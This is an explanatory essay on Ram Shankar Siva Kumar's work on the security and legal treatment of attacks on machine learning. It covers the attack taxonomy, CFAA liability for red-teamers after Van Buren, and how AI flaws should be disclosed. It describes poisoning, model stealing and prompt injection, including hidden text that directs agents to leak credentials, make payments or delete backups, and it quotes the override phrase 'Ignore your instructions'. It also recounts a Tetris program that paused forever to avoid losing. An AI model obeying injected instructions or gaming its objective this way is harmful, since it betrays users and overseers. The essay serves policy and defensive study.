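# Ram Shankar Siva Kumar's policy arguments on the security of machine learning

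## Kumar's work and the attacks it concerns

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar is a security researcher who founded Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems as a hostile user might, to find flaws before the systems reach customers. Since 2018 he has also written about public policy, mostly with lawyers and security scholars. This work covers how the law should treat people who attack machine learning systems to study them, how those people should report what they find, and how much resistance to attack a regulator can demand. Machine learning systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, which gives attackers openings that ordinary software lacks.

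Kumar, whose surname also appears in publications as "Siva Kumar", still works at Microsoft. He signed a July company post, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026), as "Data Cowboy, AI Red Team", and was still leading the team in December 2025, according to Black Hat MEA's conference page *Ram Shankar*. Ray's *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, an article on Microsoft's news site, dates the team to 2018, while CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) dates it to 2019. Kumar is also an affiliate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. He held a technology policy fellowship at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, and an undated biography, NACD's *Ram Shankar Siva Kumar*, still lists it.

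He also founded the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of techniques attackers use against machine learning. Microsoft released it with MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, in October 2020 and announced it in *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020). The matrix copies the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of conventional hacking techniques, so that security analysts would not have to learn a new scheme.

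### The attacks

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how attackers can make a machine learning system fail, leak data or expose its model, and of how to defend against them. Most of the examples below come from *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue that Kumar and a Microsoft colleague compiled with three researchers at Harvard.

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the model's input but not the model itself. For example, researchers added noise to an X-ray image, which changed a model's classification of it from normal to abnormal. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the data used to train the model. Researchers added malicious records, at a rate of 8 per cent, to the training data of a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. This changed the predicted dose by about 75 per cent for half of the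 patients.

Other attackers try to extract information. In model stealing, an attacker builds a close copy of a model from its answers to many queries. Researchers copied a credit-risk model on the commercial service BigML with 1,150 queries, in under ten minutes. Model inversion recovers private training data. Researchers with a person's name and access to a face recognition model reconstructed the face well enough for online workers to pick the person out of a line-up 95 per cent of the time. Membership inference reveals only whether a given record was in the training data, but that can still be damaging. If a hospital trained a model on its patients' records, anyone who learns that your record was in the data learns that you were a patient there.

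How well a model keeps working under this kind of pressure is its adversarial robustness.

Kumar and co-authors also judged that seven of the eleven attacks in the catalogue, including all five above, involve no break-in in the usual technical sense of unauthorized access. Someone who steals a model, for example, sends it queries, just as a paying customer does. The other four attacks do involve a break-in, through a malicious supplier, a tampered download or an ordinary software bug. The co-authors cautioned that a technical violation may not map well onto existing law, and they returned to the subject in a 2020 paper on anti-hacking law.

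The catalogue predates ChatGPT and is now dated. Kumar told CSO Online that his team's testing tool "broke" when GPT-4 arrived, because attacks that had worked on earlier systems failed on large language models, and the team had to retool completely. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a more recent taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), keeps evasion, poisoning and the privacy attacks for models that classify or predict. For models that generate text and images, it adds prompt injection, in which an attacker types hostile instructions to the model or hides them in material that the model will read.

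### Failure with and without an attacker

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* defines an intentional failure as one in which an active adversary subverts the system to reach their own goal. The second half of the paper covers unintentional failures, in which a system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome" without being attacked.

Kumar's book with the machine learning researcher Hyrum Anderson, *Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker* (2023), has a good example of each. Both examples also appear in Siva Kumar and Anderson's article in *AI Security*, which is drawn from the book's first chapter. In one, a program being trained to play Tetris learned to pause the game indefinitely, though nobody had tampered with anything. Its training penalised losing, and a paused game is never lost, so the program had done well by the literal terms of its objective.

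Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016, and it kept training on the messages people sent it. Microsoft had prepared for individual users who might try to corrupt it, but not for a coordinated group. Pranksters from Reddit and 4chan organised to flood Tay with racist messages, and soon had it posting praise of Hitler. This was a poisoning attack that required no expertise. Microsoft took Tay down within 16 hours.

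The two categories differ in whether an adversary is present. Siva Kumar and Anderson define an adversary very broadly, as anyone who acts against the designers' assumptions. This includes the participants in a 2021 workshop who painted their faces to defeat facial recognition, and job applicants who hid keywords in white text on their résumés. Most people would hesitate to call either group attackers, so a rule aimed at "adversaries" in this sense would reach well beyond criminals.

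Kumar's policy work is almost entirely about intentional failures, and it is fair to question that priority. The 2019 catalogue includes a point from other researchers that a stop sign knocked down by the wind is a more realistic danger than one altered by an attacker. The terms "intentional failures" and "unintentional failures" did catch on in government. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), guidance from a US commission discussed below, also uses them.

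### The premise and the evidence for it

All the policy work rests on one premise, which Siva Kumar and Anderson state as follows: "Organizations that adopt AI also adopt AI's risks and vulnerabilities." They add that these organisations are not ready. Laboratory demonstrations support the claim about vulnerabilities well, and the book goes further, comparing attack odds to argue that AI is far more open to attack than operating systems. The claim that organisations are unready needs separate evidence about the organisations themselves.

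The main evidence comes from interviews by Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The eight researchers, all at Microsoft, interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. In some organisations, one person held both roles. All 28 organisations said that the security of their AI systems mattered to them, but only five had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to it. One analyst, who worried daily about targeted phishing and malware, said that it "looks futuristic". Asked which single attack would hurt most, ten respondents chose poisoning, perhaps because they remembered Tay, and six chose model stealing. Nobody chose the machine learning supply chain or software dependencies, meaning the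 models and code that an organisation takes from elsewhere.

The survey's best-known figure, that 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems, comes from its introduction and needs correcting. The findings section gives 22 of 25, because three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer, so the introduction evidently counts those three as unprepared. The correction only lowers the share from 89 to 88 per cent. The makeup of the sample matters more. Kumar and his co-authors acknowledge that it leaves out start-ups, leans heavily towards security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare, and comes mostly from the United States and Europe. They also chose organisations with fairly mature machine learning programmes. I would expect such organisations to be better prepared than most, which makes the result more worrying if anything, though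 28 interviews are too few to settle the question.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites similar results from Boenisch and colleagues, who interviewed 72 practitioners and found low awareness of security and privacy threats.

The other piece of evidence is the final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018 and which reported in March 2021. Kumar's Berkman Klein biography accurately states that his work "appeared notably" in it. In the chapter *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, the commission wrote that "adversarial attacks are happening and already impacting commercial ML systems", and that only three of 28 organisations had the right tools. Its footnotes lead to the October 2020 Microsoft post, which Kumar wrote with Ann Johnson, for the first claim and to the survey for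 the second. Kumar and Anderson later quote the commission's sentence in their book as a government warning, although the claim came from Kumar's own work.

The post offers little support for the claim. Kumar and Johnson wrote that Microsoft had seen "a notable increase" in attacks over four years, but gave no count. They also cited a market forecast and two formal notices, which concerned flaws in machine learning systems rather than attacks on them. The commission did have some independent material, such as an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that less than 1 per cent of AI research funding goes to security. The commission recommended that every government agency work out how attackers could target its key AI systems, and that the government create dedicated red teams.

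A more cautious assessment came from a workshop that Georgetown and Stanford held in July 2022. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) wrote that attacks had "mostly occurred in research settings", with some evidence of real hackers exploiting deep learning systems. They expected more attacks wherever there was money or strategic advantage to be gained. Kumar helped organise the workshop and co-wrote the report, so the assessment is partly his own. The report is a better guide to the situation in 2023 than the 2020 post.

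Incidents in 2025 and 2026 show that criminals now attack AI systems, often through the ordinary software around the model. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) examines attacks that included credential theft, cryptomining and break-ins through LiteLLM, a gateway to language models. The security vendor Mindgard cites an IBM study of 602 breached organisations, more than 20 per cent of which reported breaches aimed at their AI models or applications. Kumar's own team now studies the supply chain, which was nobody's main worry in 2020. Its paper *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and model files can lead to an attacker's code running on a victim's machine.

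### The texts and how to read them

The main texts and talks, in date order:

- October 2018: *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, on how the law should respond when attackers make these systems fail.
- November 2019: *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, the catalogue of attacks and accidents.
- February 2020: the industry survey.
- April 2020: *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, on the political side of attacks and defences, and *The Case for AI Insurance*, with Frank Nagle, on what the attacks mean for businesses.
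- July 2020: *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, on how security testing can fall foul of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal anti-hacking law.
- October 2020: the post that launched the Threat Matrix.
- April 2023: the Georgetown and Stanford report, which includes recommendations on sharing information about flaws.
- May 2023: *Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker*, on which Kumar also gave a talk at Harvard that October.
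- January 2025: *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), whose authors expect defenders to bring prompt injection largely under control, as they did with an older class of software bug.
- 2025: a keynote at BlueHat India on threats to AI, which went out as an episode of The BlueHat Podcast, *Ignore Ram Shankar Siva Kumar's Previous Directions* (2025), and a December talk at Black Hat MEA on the 100 red-teaming exercises.
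- July 2026: the post announcing the External Red Team Alliance, through which Microsoft funds and works with outside researchers.

Only the last of the written items lists Kumar as sole author. The survey has eight authors, and the 2023 report has seventeen, who state that they do not necessarily endorse each recommendation in isolation. Legal scholars share the credit for the legal arguments. It is therefore safer to read a given claim as a group's position than as Kumar's personal view.

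Kumar's employer also sells AI services and security products. Talk of rising attacks helps its security business, and a large vendor has a stake in who is responsible for flaws. One example shows how these interests might affect the survey's analysis. Ten of the 28 organisations bought machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. The Microsoft authors describe this as a "mismatch between expectations and reality". A regulator could equally see it as a reasonable demand on the provider.

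Kumar's policy arguments do not all favor Microsoft, since legal protection for people who attack commercial AI systems would also cover people who attack Microsoft's. But under the new alliance, Microsoft has made gifts to 18 university labs on six continents. Although the gifts are unrestricted, they mean that some of the researchers best placed to check AI vendors' claims receive money from Microsoft.

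## Legal protection for researchers who attack machine learning systems

The people best placed to check a vendor's claims about an AI system often have to attack the system to do it. In the United States, this can expose them to lawsuits or prosecution. In his legal papers, Kumar tries to determine when they face these risks.

In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) examined how US law would treat scenarios from the technical literature. The main federal computer crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), dates from 1984 and prohibits accessing a computer without authorization or damaging one. Someone who tampers with a model while a victim is downloading it plainly violates the CFAA. Poisoning plausibly violates it too, at least where the attacker corrupts a medical dataset and patients' doses change. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a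 harder case, because Microsoft built it to learn from whatever people told it, and it is unclear when such a system counts as damaged. Siva Kumar and his co-authors also thought the CFAA might cover evasion. They argued that someone who doctors a cheque so that a bank's software reads a higher amount has sent the bank "code" that causes damage, namely the lost money. Two years later, Siva Kumar and a partly different group took the opposite view on evasion.

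Copyright law protects vendors less than they tend to assume. After researchers showed that they could copy models hosted on BigML, the company replied that intellectual property law would still discourage theft, but Kumar and co-authors doubted this. Copyright protects a program's code as a written work, not what the program does, so a rebuilt model that behaves like the original but runs on different code probably does not infringe. Copyright does not cover facts either, which leaves many recovered training records unprotected, though photographs and recordings can be copyrighted. A model might qualify as a trade secret if its owner took reasonable precautions to keep it secret. A contract can forbid copying, but it binds only the vendor's own users.

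Siva Kumar and his co-authors give the example of an accident in which a consumer drone causes damage after an attacker fools its image recognition. Courts have generally not held software vendors liable for attacks on ordinary software, and in 2018 judges had no industry standard for measuring the drone maker's precautions. The model might also come from academics, use open-source libraries and run on a commercial cloud, so it is hard to say who is to blame.

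The paper recommends that machine learning researchers benchmark attacks and defences, which would help courts tell negligent development from responsible development. It also recommends building systems that log attacks and raise alerts, so that investigators can trace the culprit. A third recommendation concerns civil liberties. The first two would mostly help victims and prosecutors. The paper contains much less about the position of researchers who attack systems in good faith.

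Kumar also discussed these questions with policy and legal professionals in a 2020 RSA Conference panel titled *Am I allowed to subvert machine learning for fun and profit?* The other panellists were Nicholas Carlini of Google Brain, Betsy Cooper of the Aspen Institute and the Microsoft lawyer Cristin Goodwin.

### A paying customer and the anti-hacking law

Siva Kumar turned to the researchers themselves in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), written with the legal scholars Jonathon Penney and Kendra Albert and the security technologist Bruce Schneier. The paper extends *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, a 2018 article by Ryan Calo and others. In a Tech Policy Lab talk about that article, which has the same title, a speaker put the difficulty concisely: "just because you're doing something funny doesn't mean there's a break-in."

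Two provisions of the CFAA matter most. Section 1030(a)(2) makes it illegal to obtain information by deliberately accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". Section 1030(a)(5)(A) prohibits knowingly sending a "program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally causing damage without authorization. The statute defines damage to include anything that impairs the "integrity or availability" of a computer system or the data on it. Prosecutors can bring charges under either provision, and victims can sue.

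Someone with a valid account has some authorization, so the dispute is about when they exceed it. By 2020, seven federal appeals courts had split four to three on the question. The First, Fifth, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, which include Massachusetts, Texas and Illinois, took the broad view that using a system for an improper purpose was enough, and that usually meant breaking an agreement, a policy or terms of service. The Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits, which include New York and California, took the narrow view that a user had to get around a technical barrier to reach information that was closed to them for any purpose. The same experiment could therefore be a federal crime in Massachusetts but lawful in California.

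To see what this meant in practice, Kumar and co-authors imagined a customer who pays for an image recognition service, sends it pictures and gets labels back. The customer knows nothing about the algorithm and cannot see the training data. The terms of service, which they based on Google's, forbid reverse engineering, disrupting the service, building databases from its content, making derivative works and misrepresenting where content came from. They then assessed eight attacks:

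| Attack | 1030(a)(2), narrow reading | 1030(a)(2), broad reading | 1030(a)(5)(A), damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | No | No | No |
| Model inversion | No | Possible | No |
| Membership inference | No | Possible | No |
| Model stealing | No | Possible | No |
| Reprogramming the system | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning | No | Possible | Yes |
| Attacking the supply chain | Yes | Yes | Possible |
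| Exploiting software dependencies | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Evasion creates no liability anywhere in the table. The customer sends a picture, as the service allows, and gets a wrong label. They don't bypass any barrier or break any of the terms, and the model is unchanged, so there is no damage.

Model stealing also consists of ordinary queries and leaves the model unharmed. One team copied commercial models this way for less than $3. A court that took the broad reading might still treat rebuilding a model as reverse engineering, or the copy as a derivative work, both of which the terms of service forbid. It might equally decide that terms of service cannot stop people from drawing inferences from answers they paid for, so a violation is classed as "possible". Model inversion and membership inference are classed the same way for similar reasons.

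Poisoning changes the model. If a service retrains on customers' feedback and one customer supplies false corrections, everyone else gets a worse product. That impairs the system's integrity, and under section 1030(a)(5)(A) it does not matter that the customer was allowed to send feedback.

The last two rows of the table are conventional hacking.

Two of the other entries, reprogramming and evasion, look less certain than the table suggests. Reprogramming means getting a model to do a job its owner never intended, such as making an image classifier count squares. The paper treats this as damage, but the attacker again only sends special queries, and the model is unchanged. If evasion causes no damage, it is hard to see why reprogramming must. Evasion falls outside the broad reading only because the assumed terms do not mention it. If the vendor had banned attempts to fool the model, the entry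 would have been at least "possible".

### Whether a narrow reading improves security

The Supreme Court was due to settle the split in *Van Buren v. United States*. Kumar and co-authors predicted that it would choose the narrow reading and argued that this would make machine learning more secure.

They also argue that vendors who cannot use terms of service to threaten attackers with the CFAA will have a strong incentive to build technical protections. This assumes that vendors neglect security because they feel legally safe. The Microsoft survey of the same year suggests a simpler explanation, since few of the 28 organisations had even a working knowledge of the attacks. Good protections may also not exist. Musser and colleagues note that fixing a flaw in a model can require expensive retraining, which may worsen its ordinary performance, and that sometimes no fix is feasible. So the incentive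 is probably real but weak. New barriers would also restrict outside researchers, who would need permission to test them, because under the narrow reading bypassing a technical barrier makes access illegal.

The argument about deterrence is stronger. Security researchers read terms of service and may drop a project or keep quiet about the results because of them, while ordinary users don't read them and criminals ignore them. Siva Kumar and co-authors call expansive terms "a legalistic form of security theater". They offer no measurements, but *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, 2024) cites a 2017 study by Gamero-Garrido and colleagues that found evidence of legal risk discouraging research on vulnerabilities. The argument overlooks business rivals, however. The CFAA might well deter a company from copying a competitor's model, because the company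 has lawyers who read contracts and assets worth suing for.

Kumar and co-authors add that vendors who suffer losses can still sue under state law, for example for breach of contract. Such suits are possible, but a contract claim is little help against a stranger who obtains a stolen model from somebody else. Vendors can bring the same suits against researchers, so a narrow reading of the CFAA reduces the chilling effect on research without ending it. A vendor with stronger contract claims also has less need for the technical protections that a narrow reading is supposed to encourage.

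### What *Van Buren* changed

Nathan Van Buren, a police officer, searched a police database for information to sell to a buyer who was part of an FBI sting. He was convicted under section 1030(a)(2) of the CFAA, but in June 2021 the Supreme Court sided with him by six votes to three. It described access as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot enter a computer system or a particular area within it. Van Buren had permission to use the database, so his reasons for using it were irrelevant. According to the Congressional Research Service, the test the government wanted would have tied liability to a broad array of restrictions, including terms of service. Kerr, who had filed a brief in favour of a technical test, wrote in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren* (2021) that the CFAA "does not make it a crime to break a promise online."

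The prediction was right, and most of the table's column for the broad reading no longer applies. Model stealing, model inversion and membership inference, which had been possible violations in four circuits, should no longer violate section 1030(a)(2) anywhere. Reprogramming and poisoning also no longer fall under that section, but the table's entries for them under the damage provision, section 1030(a)(5)(A), still apply. The Court was interpreting the words "exceeds authorized access", which that provision does not use, so a researcher who poisons a live product has no more protection than before. Supply chain attacks and software exploits still involve bypassing a barrier to access. The ruling also helped defendants in civil cases because, as Albert and colleagues point out, the Court indicated that the "loss" a plaintiff claims must come from technological harm.

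In its eighth footnote, however, the Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers can close a gate or whether contracts and policies can too. Schneier (2021), in *The Supreme Court Narrowed the CFAA*, welcomed the ruling for security researchers but found the footnote confusing, since the case seemed to have answered that question. The digital rights group EFF also thought the footnote odd and relayed Kerr's suggestion that it may have been necessary to keep six justices in the majority. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* concludes that the Court "stopped short of completely resolving the circuit split."

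The imaginary customer therefore still faces some risk, though probably not much. The terms in the example mostly restrict how customers use the service and its answers, just as Van Buren's employer restricted how he used a database he could open. A vendor would have a better case if its terms put something off limits altogether, such as the hidden instructions that steer a chatbot.

Siva Kumar, Albert, Penney and Schneier presented their analysis at the Black Hat security conference that August. The slides, by Siva Kumar and Albert (2021), are titled *Smashing the ML Stack for Fun and Lawsuits*. In SC Media's *Hacking laws are a round hole for machine learning's square peg*, Albert compares the attacks to Go Fish, the children's game in which players ask each other for cards. The attacker asks questions and never enters any area of the computer.

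### Language models

That comparison is harder to make for chatbots. *Ignore the Law* (Siva Kumar and Penney, 2023), a workshop poster, examined the legal risks of prompt injection, and the 2024 paper with Albert gives the full analysis. In a typical application, the user's message passes through a safety filter, is combined with hidden instructions from the provider and goes to the model, whose answer passes through a second filter. Someone with no right to use the system who breaks in and extracts information is almost certainly liable, even with good intentions, because courts ask only whether the person meant to gain access. Most testers, however, have an account. If one of them gets the model to reveal private training data, liability depends on what the "areas" of a language model are, and the Supreme Court's examples of areas were files, folders and databases.

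Albert and colleagues find passages in *Van Buren* that support both sides. Some require a person to *enter* an area that is closed to them. A user who types into the same box as everyone else has not done that, and is more like a thief who talks through a closed door and tricks somebody inside into revealing a secret. Other passages require only that a person *obtain information* located in an off-limits area, which would cover the trick as well. On that reading, even a simple safety filter might count as a closed gate. They conclude that "a reasonable case can be made" for liability, including for good-faith testing, though not a definitive one. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, also argues that some prompt injection may violate federal law.

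This outlook is worse for researchers than the 2020 paper led them to expect, partly because of a problem with its argument about vendors. Vendors have since built filters as technical barriers, and those filters may be what makes testing illegal.

In the 2024 paper, the co-authors suggest that more conduct would be illegal if a language model is just a powerful database with no separate areas inside it. The opposite seems at least as likely, because Van Buren won on the grounds that he had permission to use the database he misused, and a chatbot's customer could make the same argument.

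Their argument about damage is stronger. Courts have mostly held that disclosing information does not damage a computer, so a prompt that only extracts secrets should not violate section 1030(a)(5)(A). But in *Pulte Homes*, an appeals court found that a union's barrage of calls and emails could count as damage because it reduced the company's ability to use its own systems. Prompts that corrupt the answers other customers receive could count too. Albert and colleagues say only that making a model do unintended tasks could be damage where it affects other users. That is more cautious and more convincing than the unqualified "yes" for reprogramming in 2020.

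In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in a web page or an email, and an innocent user's software fetches them. It is therefore debatable whether the attacker accessed or transmitted anything.

Researchers could also raise a free speech defence. Most prompts are plain English, and the co-authors doubt that a court would let the government punish someone for typing "Ignore your instructions". The closest precedent is a 2008 case in which the Massachusetts transit authority went to court over a talk by MIT students on how to ride the subway for free. It argued that the talk itself would transmit harmful "information" under the CFAA. The judge thought this reading too broad, but the case settled without a written opinion, so it is a weak precedent. A court could also decide that a prompt works like code, whatever language it is in, and so deserves less protection.

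### New offences and new protections

Musser, Kumar and colleagues advised in 2023 against any new law to punish attacks on AI. They accepted that the CFAA may not cover attacks that involve no unauthorized access. But they expected a law against "AI hacking" to be too broad, as critics say the CFAA is, and thought other laws probably cover malicious attacks already. They preferred to see what the courts would do. The worry about overreach is well founded, since by their own account it is hard to distinguish an attack from ordinary behaviour such as wearing sunglasses in front of a facial recognition camera.

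*Ignore Prior Instructions*, an article in the Cornell Policy Review, argues that existing law is not enough because cybercrime law does not adequately cover indirect prompt injection. Its examples include hidden text that directs an AI agent to leak credentials or make a $5,000 payment. A thief who takes money this way might be charged with wire fraud even if the CFAA does not apply. The gap is more worrying for sabotage, such as hidden commands to delete backups, because the attacker may gain nothing.

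Leaving matters to the courts also keeps researchers uncertain in the meantime, and a case that might resolve the uncertainty can settle first, as the subway case did. Opposing new offences is compatible with wanting new protections, and by 2024 Kumar, Albert and Penney wanted voluntary safe harbors and legislation to narrow the CFAA.

A safe harbor is a promise or rule that protects good-faith researchers from legal action or account bans. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and 22 co-authors called for legal and technical safe harbors in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, and more than 350 other people signed an open letter in support. Because liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) depends largely on authorization, a company can remove most of the legal risk by consenting in advance, without new legislation. Many organizations already authorize some testing through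 their disclosure policies. However, the company being tested sets the conditions, and companies do not always tolerate adversarial prompting. In February 2024, OpenAI told a court that the *New York Times*, which was suing it over copyright, had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use.

A vendor's consent also covers only the vendor's own systems. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) warned in August that companies testing AI agents face legal risks of their own. If a test involves reduced safeguards, the firm advises companies to record the risk assessment, the containment measures and who approved the decision. These records could help rebut a charge of recklessness.

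The Justice Department moved towards a public safe harbor in 2022, when it announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the CFAA. Albert and colleagues object that this is only a policy, which the department could change at any time. The policy also does not stop companies from suing. The law firm Proskauer noted that the department also seems to have kept the option of charging users who violate a blanket written ban on access to particular files or databases, a kind of contractual restriction that the Supreme Court's footnote left unresolved.

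Section 1201 of US copyright law creates a separate risk because it prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions, under a process set out in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. One existing exemption covers good-faith security research. Supporters of AI research sought another for work on the trustworthiness of generative AI, including studies of bias, which may not count as security research. The Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024. It accepted that the research was important, but concluded that the obstacles came from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not remove. On that view, a safe harbor against account bans would help these researchers more than a change to section 1201.

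No exemption specifically for AI research is in force in late 2026. The security exemption looks likely to be renewed. Four of the 43 renewal petitions filed by August were for it, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research. The U.S. Copyright Office issued its proposed rules on October 28. They would fast-track every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, according to Gayed (2026) in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*. Renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

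Other countries are considering more lasting protection. In August 2026 Germany's main computer science society called for the hacking offence to require intent to cause harm, and cited Belgium, Poland and Portugal as countries that already protect ethical hackers. Latvia consulted on a legal safe harbor the same month, according to *Policy Pulse*. In Britain, a proposed amendment to a cybersecurity bill would require the government to review whether researchers need a statutory defence, but would not create one. Two earlier attempts at reform failed in 2024 and 2025.

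## What counts as an AI vulnerability and how it should be reported

A researcher who is safe from lawsuits still needs somewhere to send a finding. Flaws in ordinary software are usually reported through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately, the vendor gets time to fix it, and then one or both publish it. Two public systems support this process. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which MITRE runs, gives each known flaw in a product its own identifier, so everyone can tell they are discussing the same one. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on how easy it is to exploit and how much harm it could do.

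*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) explains that the US government's vulnerability database lists only flaws that have an identifier. When a federal rule requires agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean "in the database". Commercial scanning tools rely on the same identifiers, so security teams can easily overlook a flaw that lacks one.

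### The case for extending the existing system

In a 2023 report written after the Georgetown and Stanford workshop, Musser, Kumar and colleagues urged researchers and companies to experiment with applying CVE, CVSS and coordinated disclosure to AI flaws too. Workshop participants accepted that AI flaws are different, but thought the differences too small to justify separate processes. CSET, the Georgetown centre that published the report, says a majority of participants endorsed the recommendations, though individual authors may not endorse each one.

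The report takes its definition of a vulnerability from CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates disclosures. A vulnerability is a set of conditions or behaviours that "allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". In an AI system, it may be in the model or in how the model interacts with other components.

Musser and colleagues identify four differences between AI vulnerabilities and ordinary software ones:

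- They arise from a complex interaction between the training data and the training algorithm. Developers can rarely predict them before training ends, and nobody can test every possible input afterwards.
- They are hard to patch, because a fix may mean costly retraining or may not exist.
- They can be short-lived or local. Some vendors constantly retrain a model on new data, and others run a slightly different version on each device, so an attack that works on one version may fail on the next.
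- It is often unclear what counts as a vulnerability.

The first three differences make disclosure harder, but ordinary software has milder versions of them. System administrators already leave some vulnerable machines online because patching them is difficult. Vendors can also reduce a flaw's impact without removing it, for example by filtering what reaches the model. The fourth difference is harder to deal with, because nobody can report, score or fix a vulnerability until people agree that it is one.

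### Sunglasses and a spam filter

The report gives the example of someone wearing sunglasses in front of a facial recognition camera. Under the CERT definition, whether this exposes a vulnerability depends on the system's security policy. If an office door opens only for employees it recognises, an employee in sunglasses has to wait outside, but no intruder gets in. If police use the same software to search a crowd for a wanted person, sunglasses could defeat its purpose. The definition can handle both cases if the policy is written down, but an "implicit" policy leaves plenty of room for argument about what the system must do.

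The CVE rules don't settle the argument either. They leave most decisions to the organisations that assign identifiers, and anything a product's owner considers a vulnerability counts as one. But as Musser and colleagues point out, an AI product may not have a single obvious owner. One company may own the base model and another the adapted version, while a third holds a patent on the training algorithm.

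In September 2022, they knew of only one CVE entry for a flaw in a machine learning model, CVE-2019-20634, in Proofpoint's email protection product. An attacker could copy the spam filter's model and use the copy to get past the filter. Cattell and Ghosh (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, explain that the product revealed the model's exact output, which greatly reduced the number of queries an attacker needed. Proofpoint responded by limiting the information the product returned.

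This case suited the existing system unusually well because Proofpoint owned the product and could fix the problem without retraining the model. In a similar case, the security firm Skylight Cyber found a vulnerability in Cylance's malware detector. CERT published a notice about it, but the vulnerability never received a CVE identifier.

Spring and colleagues explored a much harder case in a thought experiment. CERT had published a notice warning that attackers can force classifiers trained with gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, to make arbitrary errors. The researchers asked what would happen if this flaw received a CVE identifier, and concluded that it qualified under the rules. Since nobody knew a secure way to train a model with gradient descent, one identifier would cover every system that used it.

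The CVSS score was less sensible. CVSS scores are based on the reasonable worst case, which here was a remote attacker who needed no account or help from a user and could perhaps crash a self-driving car. That gives the maximum score of 10.0. Spring and colleagues thought this was out of line with the scores of other flaws and suspected that CVSS was at fault. There was also no vendor to notify, because nobody owns gradient descent. Several of the researchers preferred to treat such problems as categories of weakness, and suggested doing the same for the attacks in Kumar's 2019 catalogue.

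Their argument counts against giving identifiers to algorithms, but much less against giving them to products. A trained model in a commercial product has a vendor and customers, even if its exact version is hard to determine. Jonathan Spring later helped organise the 2022 workshop, which may be why the 2023 report recommends experiments instead of assuming that the existing processes will work.

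### A separate process for flaws beyond security

Cattell and Ghosh disagree with the report more fundamentally. They want a separate process, coordinated flaw disclosure, partly because many serious complaints about AI concern bias or other harms rather than security. They also note that users expect models to make some mistakes, so one spam message in an inbox is not worth a formal report, though an easy, repeatable way past the filter is.

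Under the proposal, the vendor publishes a statement of what the system is for, how well it should perform and which known flaws the vendor will not fix soon. For example, the vendor of a malware detector might promise that it will flag no more than one harmless file in a thousand. Someone who finds a possible flaw submits examples that appear to break such a promise. If the vendor rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine the vendor's confidential data. Automated tests check whether accepted flaws return in later versions.

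This would help with the sunglasses problem, because the vendor would have to state whether the system should recognise people who wear them. However, a vendor can exclude many flaws by promising very little. Cattell and Ghosh acknowledge that a company releasing a base model for others to build on can do this. The panel protects finders from unfair rejections, but it doesn't stop vendors from writing evasive statements of purpose.

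The 2023 report partly supports their position. Several workshop participants thought AI vulnerabilities resembled algorithmic bias more than software bugs in some respects, and the report advises security researchers to consult people who study bias. But such consultation does not give someone who discovers a biased model anywhere to report it.

### Who should be told

Coordinated disclosure keeps a flaw secret for a limited time so that the vendor can prepare a patch. If a flaw can't be patched, the case for temporary secrecy is much weaker. Workshop participants reached no consensus on how to handle such flaws. One argued for more secrecy, because publishing an unfixable flaw helps attackers, while another argued that users should be told promptly so that they can protect themselves.

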